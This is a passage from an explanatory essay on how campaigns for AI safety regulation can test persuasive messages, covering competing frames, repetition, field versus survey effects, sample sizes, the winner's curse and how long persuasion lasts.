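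The campaign could ask people before the experiment whether they have heard the argument, then look at the effect among those who say no. This helps a little, but people who haven't heard a prominent argument probably follow the news less and care less about politics, so their reactions can't show exactly how everyone else would have reacted the first time.

### When somebody replies

Most message tests show participants one message without an opposing one. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued in 2004 that citizens in a democracy usually hear rival frames, and that experiments with only one frame exaggerate how easily opinion moves.

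In 2007, Druckman and his fellow political scientist Dennis Chong published two experiments, one about a plan to limit urban growth and the other about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants saw frames from only one side, and others saw competing frames from both. Chong and Druckman also varied how strong the frames were and how often people saw them. They had chosen the strong and weak frames by asking other people to rate them.

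Frames still affected opinions when they competed, but their effects changed. When people saw strong frames from opposing sides, their opinions tended to end up near those of people who had seen no frame. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, the strong one usually prevailed, and in some cases the weak one pushed people away from the position it supported. Someone who hears a weak argument alongside a good one may decide that the weak argument's side has nothing better to offer.

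A campaign that tested messages A and B without an opposing reply could choose the wrong one. Suppose A raises support by 4 points and B by 3, but the most common reply is that warnings of disaster within our lifetimes are science fiction. That reply might cut A's effect to 1 point but B's only to 2, since B makes no claim about dates. Testing each message with and without the reply would reveal this. The Engagious dial tests used separate scripts for the two sides, so they can't show how much of either script's effect remains after people hear the other.

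The reply in such a test should be persuasive. In Teneo's British test, the one argument in favour of AI that worked had several times the effect of either leaflet. A campaign that writes the reply itself will be tempted to write one it can beat.

Opponents of regulation can also pay to be heard. Leading the Future, an American political committee that favours light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Voters in a contested race may hear from both groups, so they will seldom be in the situation that a survey without opposing messages tests.

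Party leaders could change the contest between messages more than money does. In a 2013 study, Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave Americans arguments about offshore drilling and about legal status for young immigrants. Participants who believed the parties were not far apart followed the stronger argument, while those who believed the parties were sharply divided tended to follow their own party, even if it had the weaker argument. If the parties become sharply divided over AI regulation, tests run before the split could overstate how much wording matters. A campaign should then care more about who delivers its message.

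### The tenth leaflet

Campaigns repeat their messages, and a test with one exposure can't show what repetition does. Repetition first of all reaches more people. If a random 5% of households read a leaflet each time it is delivered, about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will have read it at least once after ten deliveries. If reading it has a 4-point effect, the overall gain rises from 0.2 points after one delivery to 1.6 after ten, even if rereading adds nothing. But attention isn't random. If the same 5% read the leaflet every time and everyone else throws it away, the gain stays at 0.2.

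Repetition may also change how people respond to a message they have already read. In a 1979 study by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, students heard the same message one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but fell by the fifth. Plausibly, the first few hearings help people follow an argument, and after that they grow bored or start to look for flaws in it. Chong and Druckman found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, so improving a weak message should help more than repeating it.

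A single-exposure test could therefore underrate or overrate a message that a campaign plans to repeat. A subtle argument might seem useless after one reading but become more persuasive by the third, while a shocking one might score best in the test but irritate people who have seen it repeatedly for a month.

### Survey experiments beside real news

When a story breaks in the news, how much attention people pay to it, what competes with it and how often it is repeated all vary at once. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) checked survey experiments against real news events that conveyed the same facts.

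The first event Barabas and Jerit studied was an April 2007 report by the trustees of Medicare and Social Security, the American programmes for older people's health care and pensions. The month before, they had told randomly chosen participants in two surveys that Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018 and Social Security's in 2040. They ran these experiments before the report so that news coverage of it would not have informed the control group. After the report came out, they asked the same questions of people they had not given this information, reinterviewing the control group in one survey and drawing a new sample in the other.

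In both survey experiments, people who read the information were more likely to know that Medicare would run short first. In one, 61% of them knew this, compared with 47% of the control group. In the other, the figures were 58% and 35%. Even so, about four in ten readers didn't give the right answer shortly afterwards, so some people don't take in a message even when a survey puts it in front of them.

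The news had no visible effect on the public as a whole. In the reinterviewed group, 47% knew the answer before the report and 45% afterwards. But only about 30% mainly used a news source that had carried the dates, and their knowledge rose by 13 points relative to everyone else. Barabas and Jerit found much the same with their second event, the launch of a new citizenship test in October 2008. Reading about it in a survey raised knowledge by 15 points, and the news raised it by 11 points among people whose main source had covered it.

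The table shows the averages across the three comparisons. The news figures cover only the people most likely to have come across the story.

| Outcome | Survey experiments | Real news, likely exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the fact | 17 points | 11 points |
| Changed a related belief | 7 points | 1 point |

The belief questions asked, for example, whether Medicare was in crisis or whether immigrants take jobs. Barabas and Jerit suggest that people in a survey digest information more thoroughly than people following the news, and so draw conclusions they otherwise wouldn't. For a campaign, that would be the more worrying gap. A person who reads in a survey that AI company heads have warned of extinction, and is immediately asked about safety testing, has a reason to connect the two. Someone who sees the same warning on the evening news may remember it but never think about legislation.

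The evidence for this gap is only moderate. Barabas and Jerit calculate that if the news had changed beliefs as much as the surveys did, all three comparisons would still have missed the effect about 17% of the time. The evidence for learning from the news is also weak, since none of the effects would be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

They also argue that competing stories weaken a message even among people who receive it. They point to their largest gap in knowledge, 22 points in the survey against 9 in the news, and say a lack of exposure couldn't explain it because they had identified people whose news source carried the facts. But that survey didn't ask about news sources. They used a college degree as a stand-in, and many graduates will have missed a story about Medicare's trust fund. Where they did know people's main source, the gaps were small,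 at 15 points against 13 and 15 against 11. For simple facts, then, most of the shortfall in the wider public could come from people never seeing the story.

People who follow a particular newspaper also differ from those who don't, a problem that random assignment would have avoided. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, used a stronger design for comparing settings, randomly assigning registered voters in one city to either a laboratory experiment or a field experiment. A campaign about AI risk could do something similar by showing a leaflet to one random group in a survey, mailing it to another, and later asking both groups and a control group the same questions.

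### Why researchers still make people read

Defenders of forced exposure can accept all of this and still think it the right design for testing whether an argument works on people who hear it, since the test requires participants to hear the argument. Barabas and Jerit liken survey experiments to an existence proof because the experiments show what effects might look like if the whole population received a message.

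There is also a practical reason to test a leaflet on people who have to read it. When only 5% of people read it, a 4-point effect among readers shrinks 20-fold, to 0.2 points overall. The sample needed grows with the square of that ratio, so measuring the smaller effect with the same relative precision would take about 400 times as many people. Few campaigns could afford that for a first draft, and if they found no effect, they wouldn't know whether people had rejected the argument or never read it. Forced exposure rules out the second explanation. If a leaflet has no effect on people who have to read it, and most of them had not heard the argument before, spending more on delivery is unlikely to help.

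How much the campaign needs to add to the survey result depends on how it plans to deliver the message. Soares had his Harvard audience for most of an hour, and a campaigner who gets a meeting with a voter can usually count on some attention. Forced exposure imitates the first step of those encounters fairly well, but it leaves out the replies that people will hear later. For a leaflet through the door, the campaign also needs to know how many people read it. It could post a few thousand copies of A and B to randomly chosen homes, then phone a sample a week later to ask what the leaflet was about.

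## How large are the effects, and can a test tell two messages apart?

The smaller the difference between two messages' effects, the more people must read each message for a test to detect it. A campaign can choose the number of readers, but it has to guess the size of the difference. Political advertising is the best guide, because researchers in that field have run enough experiments to estimate both how large a message's effect usually is and how much effects usually differ between messages.

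### Leaflets, calls and knocks on the door

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field studies of American campaigns with nine new ones by the same researchers. In most of these studies, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, phone, advert or a visit, and researchers compared those voters' choices with the choices of voters it had not contacted.

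In the last two months before a general election, personal contact such as a visit or a call raised support for a candidate by an estimated 0.58 percentage points (95% interval −0.50 to 1.66). Mail, television and online adverts raised it by an estimated 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the older studies was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and they describe the average effect as zero. But both intervals include an effect of half a point, which could decide a tight race, so it is safer to say the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

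The same methods worked better where voters had no party label to go by. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Working America, the group that carried out their nine studies, raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points, measured a week after the visits. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left literature about a nonpartisan race for the state's Supreme Court. The conversations had no detectable effect on the presidential or Senate race, but support in the court race rose by roughly 9 points. The interval for that estimate runs from about 1 to 17 points, so the result only weakly suggests that the missing party label made the difference.

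An average effect near zero can also hide a minority of persuadable voters. Working America ran early experiments to find such voters and then concentrated on them. In a short brief, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate that this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters by polling and intuition. The evidence for such gains comes from tracking voters over time, which requires stronger assumptions than a randomised experiment.

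### Six hundred adverts

Field experiments are usually too small to compare one message with another, so campaigns compare their adverts in surveys. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and six colleagues published an analysis in the *American Political Science Review* of an archive of 146 such experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive came from Swayable, a company that tests adverts for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, and included 617 video adverts and about half a million participants. In each experiment, a control group watched an unrelated public service announcement, for instance about texting while driving.

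Swayable handed over every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns could not hide their failures. Four of the eight researchers had a financial interest in the company, but the other four analysed the data independently.

Participants rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives results in points on that scale. The researchers got similar results when they converted the answers to vote shares instead.

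| Contests | Average effect of an advert | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, all races | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The article's text puts the 2018 standard deviation at 1.5 points, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

The last column leaves out variation due to chance. Even identical adverts would get different scores from different samples, so Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much the scores should vary for that reason and treated only the excess as real. On average, across voting and a second question about how favourably people saw the candidate, the spread was about half the size of the effect, so it is common for one advert to be 50% more persuasive than the average. For voting alone in 2020, the ratio was nearer 40%, and in the races below the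 presidency the researchers could not rule out that all the adverts were equally persuasive.

Swayable's own summary of its 2020 tests covers 1,146 adverts, with an average effect of about 1 point. Only 13% of the adverts had a positive effect that the company could distinguish from zero.

Hewitt and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have predicted the better adverts. Research assistants recorded each advert's tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to, its use of facts and much else. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave a consistent and statistically significant result. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier adverts did more to make people like the candidate, though not to make them vote for the candidate. Even that result is shaky, because the assistants' ratings of pushiness had a reliability of only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

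Testing adverts should be worth the money if some are better than others and nobody can say in advance which. The researchers simulated Senate campaigns that could make an advert for $15,000, test it for $2.50 per participant, and win a vote for every $200 spent on showing an untested advert. The best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would then gain about 1,600 votes on top of the 5,000 it would have won without testing, and one with $5 million would gain about 15,200 on top of 25,000.

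These gains depend on the assumption that every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey, so that the best advert in the survey is still the best on television, and by the same ratio. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an advert's effect in the field is about a hundredth of its effect in a survey, but as far as they knew, nobody had tested whether all adverts shrink equally. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that such research overstates campaigns' influence because it isolates a message from everything else going on in an election. That is a serious objection to using the survey figures as forecasts, but it undermines the choice of advert only if real election conditions weaken some adverts more than others.

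There is some evidence that the differences between adverts are stable. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that tested policy adverts twice, six months apart. The adverts that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

### General rules of persuasion

A campaign that cannot afford a large test might prefer to follow established advice, such as telling a story or answering the other side's objections. In 2021 Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken checked how dependable such advice is by reanalysing 30 meta-analyses, which together covered 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. Each meta-analysis examined one choice in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or make a plain argument, stress gains or losses, use a strong or weak threat, or present one side of the case or both.

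The typical difference in persuasiveness between the two options was a correlation of 0.10, which O'Keefe and Hoeken call small. They calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, whereas a confidence interval shows only where the average lies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average could easily turn out worse in the next leaflet. Specifying the audience or the circumstances more closely barely helped, as 99% of the intervals for combinations of two such conditions still included both positive and negative values.

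Printed stories, for example, were more persuasive than other formats on average, with a correlation of 0.055, but the prediction interval went down to −0.127. A campaign that turned message A into a story could plausibly lose more than twice as much persuasiveness as it would expect to gain.

A "small" effect here is larger than a small effect in campaign research. On a yes-or-no question with support near 60%, a correlation of 0.10 is a gap of about 10 percentage points, ten times the gap between the two leaflets. Part of the difference is probably due to overestimated effects in these studies. Half the studies had 161 participants or fewer, while a study needs about 780 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. A small study gets a significant result mainly when luck inflates the effect, and journals tend to prefer significant results. O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that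 their averages may be too high for this reason. The Swayable archive doesn't select for significant results, and the differences in it are much smaller.

General rules are therefore a reasonable way to write a first draft, but they can't replace a test of the actual leaflets.

### 37,000 readers for each leaflet

The campaign's first test put message A at 63% and message B at 62%, with 1,000 people in each group. If those percentages are exactly right, how many people would the campaign need to test to show that A is better?

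Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. They count a gap as detected if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by luck only 5% of the time when there is no gap. Estimates vary around the true gap, so to clear that threshold 80% of the time the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. The standard error shrinks as the groups grow, and solving for the number of people in each group gives:

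*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For the leaflets, *p*₁ is 0.63 and *p*₂ is 0.62. The term in square brackets is 0.469 and the gap squared is 0.0001, so *n* is about 37,000. The campaign would need that many people per leaflet, or about 74,000 in total. At $2.50 per participant, the price used in the simulations of Senate campaigns, the test would cost about $185,000.

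The required sample is so large mainly because the gap between A and B is small, and the formula divides by the square of that gap. Detecting message A's 3-point lead over the control group would take only about 4,100 people per group. Testing whether A's lead over B differs between men and women would take more people than comparing A with B overall.

With 1,000 people per group, the campaign had about a 7% chance of detecting the 1-point gap. At that sample size, a gap has to reach about 4.2 points to count as significant, so any significant lead for A would have been at least four times the true gap. About one significant result in ten would have favoured the wrong leaflet.

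But proving that A is better is much harder than choosing it. A campaign that prints whichever leaflet scores higher doesn't need a significant result. With 1,000 people per group, it would choose A about 68% of the time. With 3,300, it would choose A 80% of the time, at about an eleventh of the cost of a conclusive test. A funder who wants to tell other groups that messages about present lives persuade better than messages about future generations needs the conclusive test.

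The campaign can also recruit fewer people by asking them about AI regulation before they read anything and adjusting for those answers in the analysis. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, about 13,000 people per group would be enough.

### The luck of the winner

Campaigns often test many messages and pick the one that scores highest. In a test of 18 messages, each read by 600 people, each score might have a standard error of about 2 points. If all 18 were equally persuasive, the top message would still beat the bottom one by about 7 points on average, by chance.

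When the messages do differ, the one with the highest score is usually effective but also helped by chance, so its measured effect is too large on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Chance has usually lowered the score of the message that comes last. When a warning about extinction comes last, as it did in Social Change Lab's British experiment, the true gap between it and the other messages is probably smaller than the measured one.

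The standard correction, called shrinkage, pulls each score towards the average of all the messages:

expected true effect = average + *w* × (measured effect − average)

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, and *s* is the standard error of each score. The weight *w* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If τ is 1 point and *s* is 2, then *w* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If a message scores 4 points above average, its true effect is expected to be only 0.8 points above average. The top scorer among 18 such messages would typically score about 4 points above average.

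The winner is still the best choice. It has about an 81% chance of being better than average, and printing it gains an expected 0.8 points over printing a message at random. A perfect test would find the best of the 18 messages, which would be about 1.8 points above average, so this test provides a little under half of the possible gain.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if every message has the same standard error, but it can reverse the order of two messages whose standard errors differ. A message that scored 5 points above average with 150 readers has a standard error of 4, and its expected lead after shrinkage is 0.3 points. It should rank below the message that scored 4 points above average with 600 readers.

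To use the formula, the campaign needs a value for τ. It can estimate τ from the variance of the scores after subtracting the part due to chance, *s*², which is the basic idea behind Hewitt and colleagues' estimates. The estimate will be rough with 18 messages and almost worthless with two, so a small campaign would have to use a figure from a larger body of tests. If τ is 1 point for leaflets like A and B, A's estimated lead shrinks from the measured 1 point to 0.3. The earlier odds of about two to one that A is the better leaflet assumed that gaps of any size were equally likely beforehand. With τ at 1 point, the odds fall to about three to two.

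The same caution applies to Teneo's finding that one argument for AI raised support by 11 points. It was the only argument in the test with a measurable effect, so chance probably inflated the result, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### From candidates to AI

Voters know a great deal about presidential candidates, which could be why adverts about them have such small effects. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, examined this in four survey experiments during the 2020 election, in which 113,742 people saw messages about the candidates. Messages about Joe Biden, whom voters knew less about, had much larger effects than messages about Donald Trump. People who read about a particular failing of Trump's rated him lower on that point, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed. Specific, factual messages also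 persuaded more than vague ones. Broockman and Kalla conclude that voters respond to new information and that party loyalty alone doesn't explain why campaigns' effects are small.

By this reasoning, messages about AI risk could have larger effects than candidate adverts, because few people have read much about mandatory safety testing and many don't know what their party thinks of it. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments fit this. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, their headlines about existential risk raised beliefs about that risk by roughly 3 to 7 points, depending on the question, while the candidate adverts had effects of 1 to 2 points. But a belief about risk may be easier to change than support for a law. Conversations with AI chatbots have shifted attitudes on policy by 10 points or more, though they require much more attention than a leaflet.

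Larger effects would make messages easier to compare only if the gaps between messages grew too. The table assumes that the spread between messages is half their average effect, as in the Swayable archive, and that support is near 60%. The typical gap is the average difference in effect between two messages picked at random.

| Average effect of a message | Typical gap between two messages | People needed per message |
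|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.6 points | 118,000 |
| 2.5 points | 1.4 points | 19,000 |
| 5 points | 2.8 points | 4,700 |
| 10 points | 5.6 points | 1,200 |

If AI messages moved support by 10 points, an ordinary survey could distinguish many of them. But few campaigns could afford a test that distinguishes messages that move support by only 2.5 points, the average for leaflets A and B.

Nobody knows whether the ratio of one half holds for AI. Messages about AI risk range from lost jobs to human extinction, so their effects may differ more than those of adverts for the same candidate. But any competent message about an unfamiliar danger may have much the same effect, because the main thing readers learn is that the danger exists. In that case, a test could show that the messages work without showing which one works best.

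### When a small effect is enough

A fraction of a percentage point can decide a close vote. Suppose 2 million people vote on a ballot measure requiring safety tests for AI, and the measure is heading for defeat by 7,000 votes. A leaflet that few voters read might still raise overall support by 0.2 points, or 4,000 people. Because each of them switches from no to yes, the margin moves by 8,000 votes and the measure passes.

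The choice between leaflets matters less than the decision to send one. If the rival leaflet raised support by 0.15 points, it would move the margin by 6,000 votes and the measure would fail. But the choice would decide the outcome only if the measure were expected to lose by between 6,000 and 8,000 votes without a leaflet, and any single contest is unlikely to fall in that narrow range. A group that sends leaflets in many contests, or to many millions of people, has more chances for a small advantage to change a result.

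A campaign trying to raise national support for safety testing from 70% to 71% has no such threshold, so the extra point matters only through what the new supporters do.

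## How long do the effects last?

A leaflet can rescue a ballot measure only if its effect lasts until people vote. In most message tests, people answer questions right after reading the message, so the tests can't show whether the effect lasts that long. Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk complained about this in 2007, writing that the periods that matter for politics are "weeks, or months, not minutes".

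To measure decay, the shrinking of an effect over time, researchers survey the same people again days or weeks later without showing them the message again. The remaining effect is the difference between the message group and the control group on the later date. Comparing readers only with their own earlier answers can mislead. Suppose 64% of the people who read a message support safety testing that day, and 64% still do a month later. If a month of bad news about AI has raised support in the control group from 60% to 63%, the message's effect has shrunk from 4 points to 1. The readers may not have forgotten anything, because the control group may have heard the same argument elsewhere.

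*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2016) gives two other reasons an effect might fade. People may forget what they read, or the original result may have been a demand effect that disappears once the pressure to please is gone. A follow-up survey therefore also checks for demand effects.

### People who don't come back

Some participants always ignore the second invitation, and this can undo the random assignment. Suppose 1,000 people read a leaflet and another 1,000 form the control group. A month later the leaflet has no effect left, and 60% of each group support safety testing. In each group, 700 people answer the second survey. Supporters and opponents in the control group are equally likely to answer, so measured support there is still 60%. But the leaflet irritated some opponents of testing, who then skipped the second survey, so 450 of the 600 supporters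 in the leaflet group answer and only 250 of the 400 opponents. Measured support in that group is 450/700, or 64%, and the campaign would wrongly conclude that a 4-point effect had lasted a month.

The campaign couldn't detect this problem by comparing return rates, which are 70% in both groups. A better check is to compare the answers that returning participants in each group gave before they read anything. In the example, the returning leaflet readers already favoured testing more than the returning control group did.

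Even if dropout is the same in every group, it changes whom the result describes. People who finish a series of surveys about politics are probably more interested in politics than those who stop after one, and they may remember arguments for longer.

### Television adverts in Texas

The best-known evidence of rapid decay comes from Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Perry. In 18 of the state's media markets, they randomly assigned when the television adverts would start and how heavily they would run. They interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day by telephone, without mentioning the adverts.

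*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in weeks when the adverts ran. The effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, and no effect remained by the primary in March. At full volume the adverts seemed to win voters for less than $5 each, but little of that support would have remained a week or two later.

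The daily polls used new people each time, so dropout between waves can't explain the sudden fall. The staggered start dates also allowed the researchers to compare markets that had the adverts with markets that did not have them yet. But they randomised only eighteen markets, so the estimate for the following week is surely not precise to two decimal places.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary campaigns. They matched about 12,000 people interviewed during the 2000 presidential race to the adverts that had run in their area over the previous six weeks, and did the same for 3,002 people in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. In the presidential race, an advert shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of one shown during the previous six weeks. They estimated that the effect halved in about four days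 for presidential adverts and in one to two days for adverts in the 2006 races.

These half-lives depend heavily on which curve the researchers fit to the data. For the presidential adverts, an exponential curve, in which the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, gave a half-life of 11 days. A power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens, gave 2 days. The steeper curves fitted somewhat better. Under all the curves, roughly 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks. Adverts in the lower races had no detectable effect after about five days.

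Nobody randomised these adverts, and campaigns choose where and when to advertise, so Hill and colleagues adjusted for other campaigning. They found no effect among people who never watched television news, who had probably seen few of the adverts. County voting returns showed much the same pattern, with adverts from the last day before the election having about 28 times the effect, per viewing, of earlier ones. The short-lived effects therefore appeared in votes as well as survey answers, and an advert whose effect fades within days can still win votes if it runs the day before the election.

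### Opinion pieces that kept half their effect

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found much more persistence. They recruited about 3,570 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to read one of five published opinion pieces or nothing. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on rail spending, climate change, a flat tax, health care for veterans, and Wall Street. Participants answered questions on all five subjects immediately, after 10 days, and after 30 days.

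On the first day, the pieces moved opinion on their own subjects by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale and had little effect on the other subjects. About half of each effect remained after 10 days. What remained had barely changed by day 30, although Coppock and colleagues had expected it to shrink further.

Of the original participants, 84% returned for the second survey and 69% for the third. Return rates did not differ significantly between the groups, which is reassuring but does not rule out the kind of dropout in the leaflet example. The researchers worried that people might remember their first answers and repeat them, so they gave a random half of participants a distracting task in the second survey.

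Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato paid the participants, and its scholars wrote four of the five pieces. However, it had agreed to publication whatever the results, and the researchers registered most of their analyses in advance. A larger concern for a campaign is that the study required people to read the pieces, and these readers spent two to four minutes on a full article.

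### When the other side speaks last

In a 2010 article, Chong and Druckman examined what happens when people receive competing frames days or weeks apart. One experiment was about the Patriot Act, an American security law, and the other was about a plan to limit urban growth. Most people gave more weight to the frame they had seen last, because the effect of the first had decayed by then. People who think carefully about arguments tended instead to keep their first opinion. Hill and colleagues describe a related experiment by the same pair in which the effects of strong arguments about urban growth had mostly worn off after 21 days, except among the few participants who most enjoyed thinking things through.

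The order of messages can therefore determine which side benefits. Suppose message A raises support for safety testing by 4 points, an opposing leaflet lowers it by 4, and both effects halve every week. If people read the two together, the effects cancel out. If the leaflet arrives three weeks after message A, only half a point of A's effect is left, and support falls to 3.5 points below where it began. A test that shows both messages in one sitting would not detect this.

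However, people in these experiments could not choose what to read between surveys. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let participants in a health care policy experiment pick their own articles. They kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and resisted later frames, apparently because they sought out articles that supported what they already thought. Some of the decay in other experiments may therefore occur because researchers control what people read. If so, the first campaign to reach people who will go on to read about AI has an advantage that an ordinary follow-up survey would understate.

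### Why adverts fade and articles last

Coppock and colleagues suggest that an immediate effect has two parts. Reading about a subject brings certain considerations to mind, which psychologists call priming, and this wears off within days. The reader may also learn something, and that lasts. Perry's main advert fits the description of priming. It showed sweeping landscapes and citizens in schools and doctors' offices, while Perry said he was proud of Texas. Texans learned little from it about Perry, who was already their governor. Gerber and colleagues also favour priming as the explanation.

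Hill and colleagues' results fit this account less well. Adverts in lower races had about five times the immediate effect of presidential ones, but the effect faded faster. On this account, adverts in House races should have a longer effect, because voters know less about House candidates than presidential ones and so should learn more from the adverts. Hill and colleagues think people who care little about a contest judge it by whatever they happen to remember, so adverts change their views easily but briefly. They had little data on early advertising in these races, so the evidence that nothing lasted is weak. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that the effects of messages about AI will last because the subject is new to people. Many voters know little about mandatory safety testing, but many also don't think about it much, so the effects could fade quickly.

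Length and attention could also matter, since an article takes minutes to read and an advert lasts seconds. The medium may matter less. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the effects of the video and the chatbot shrank by about the same amount over five weeks. The studies also differed in how much opposition the messages faced. Rival campaigns were advertising in most of the heavily advertised races that Hill and colleagues studied, but probably few of Coppock's participants came across a rebuttal to an article about rail spending.

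The studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes. A written message's effect doesn't necessarily last. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of climate change messages with 2,588 participants, put the durability of a single message at 32% after one week. After eight weeks, only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded, whether they had seen one message or three.

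### Two curves that start at the same point

Suppose message A raises support for safety testing by 4 points on the day. Researchers can describe what happens next with a curve that has a fading part and a permanent part:

effect after *t* weeks = *E* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)]

Here *E* is the immediate effect, *p* is the share of it that never fades, and *h* is the half-life of the rest. If all of a 4-point effect fades with a half-life of one week, the effect after four weeks is 4 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.25 points. If 40% is permanent, 1.6 points stay and the other 2.4 shrink to 0.15, which leaves 1.75 points.

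| Weeks after reading | All of it fades | 40% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 points | 4.00 points |
| 1 | 2.00 points | 2.80 points |
| 2 | 1.00 point | 2.20 points |
| 4 | 0.25 points | 1.75 points |
| 8 | 0.02 points | 1.61 points |

An immediate survey measures only the first row, so it can't show the difference between the two curves, however many people take part. After four weeks, one leaflet has seven times the effect of the other.

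A message that does better in an immediate test can therefore do worse later. Suppose message A starts with an effect of 4 points, all of which fades, while message B starts at 3 points and keeps 40% of them. B overtakes A after about six days. After four weeks, B's effect is 1.3 points and A's is 0.25. A would score higher in an immediate test and is the better choice for a campaign posting its leaflets the day before a vote, but a campaign posting them a month before should choose B.

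Measuring the later effects requires a large sample because the effects are small. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an effect of 1.75 points from one of 0.25 points after four weeks, with support near 60%, the campaign would need about 17,000 people in each group to answer the follow-up survey. If 69% of people return, as in the opinion-piece experiment after 30 days, it would need to start with about 24,000 per group. Starting with about 600 per group was enough for Coppock and colleagues because their articles had large effects.

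A campaign could save money by following up only the message that scored highest in the first survey, but the winner's curse would then make the effect seem to fade faster than it does. Part of that message's lead would be due to luck, and that part would disappear by the second survey even if nobody had forgotten anything.

### Follow-up surveys in AI risk tests

A short search found no test of AI risk messages that surveyed the same people again days or weeks later, though one may exist. Kestin and Soares conducted both of their surveys at the event. Hou and colleagues asked people for their views before and after they read articles in a single session. They included a set of alarming articles to check whether one session could shift views by a detectable amount, but a shift measured at the end of the session could have disappeared a week later. Engagious used different scripts in its two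 rounds of dial tests, so the difference between the rounds doesn't measure how much the effects faded.

Existential Risk Observatory states that Georgiadis did not investigate how long her effects lasted, but that about half of such effects tended to persist in previous research. If half persisted here, her participants' estimates of the chance of extinction, which rose by 6.8 points, would remain about 3.4 points higher. Coppock and colleagues found that half the effect of opinion pieces persisted, so half is a fair guess for the participants who read an article in Vox or Salon. It is probably too high for those who watched a short clip of Stephen Hawking, if the effects of clips fade like those of television adverts.

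## Do stated answers predict what people do?

Suppose the campaign surveys its participants again after a month and finds that readers of message A still support safety testing more than the control group does. It has learned that the message had a lasting effect on their answers. But the campaign also wants people to sign its petition, write to their legislators and turn up when the bill is debated, and a message that changes answers may not get anyone to do those things.

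### From worry to a public meeting

Researchers can measure a message's effect on any of several outcomes. Roughly from least to most demanding, these are concern (how dangerous people think AI is), support for a policy, the intention to do something about it, an easy act such as signing a petition, and a harder one such as spending an evening at a public meeting. Fewer people reach the more demanding outcomes.

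People can skip a step, like the participants in Engagious' first dial tests who supported regulation without worrying about catastrophe. People can also stop partway. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want AI developed more carefully, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. If that is right, the campaign may gain more by getting existing supporters to act than by raising support another percentage point.

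Summaries of a test often describe a different outcome from the one the researchers measured. A University of Zurich news release says that texts about existential threats "amplified fears", but Hoes and Gilardi's results concern judgements of risk. Someone can raise their estimate of a danger without feeling more afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues went further, from survey answers to action, when they used a MaxDiff ranking to conclude which themes would mobilize the public.

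### Guessing what the researcher wants

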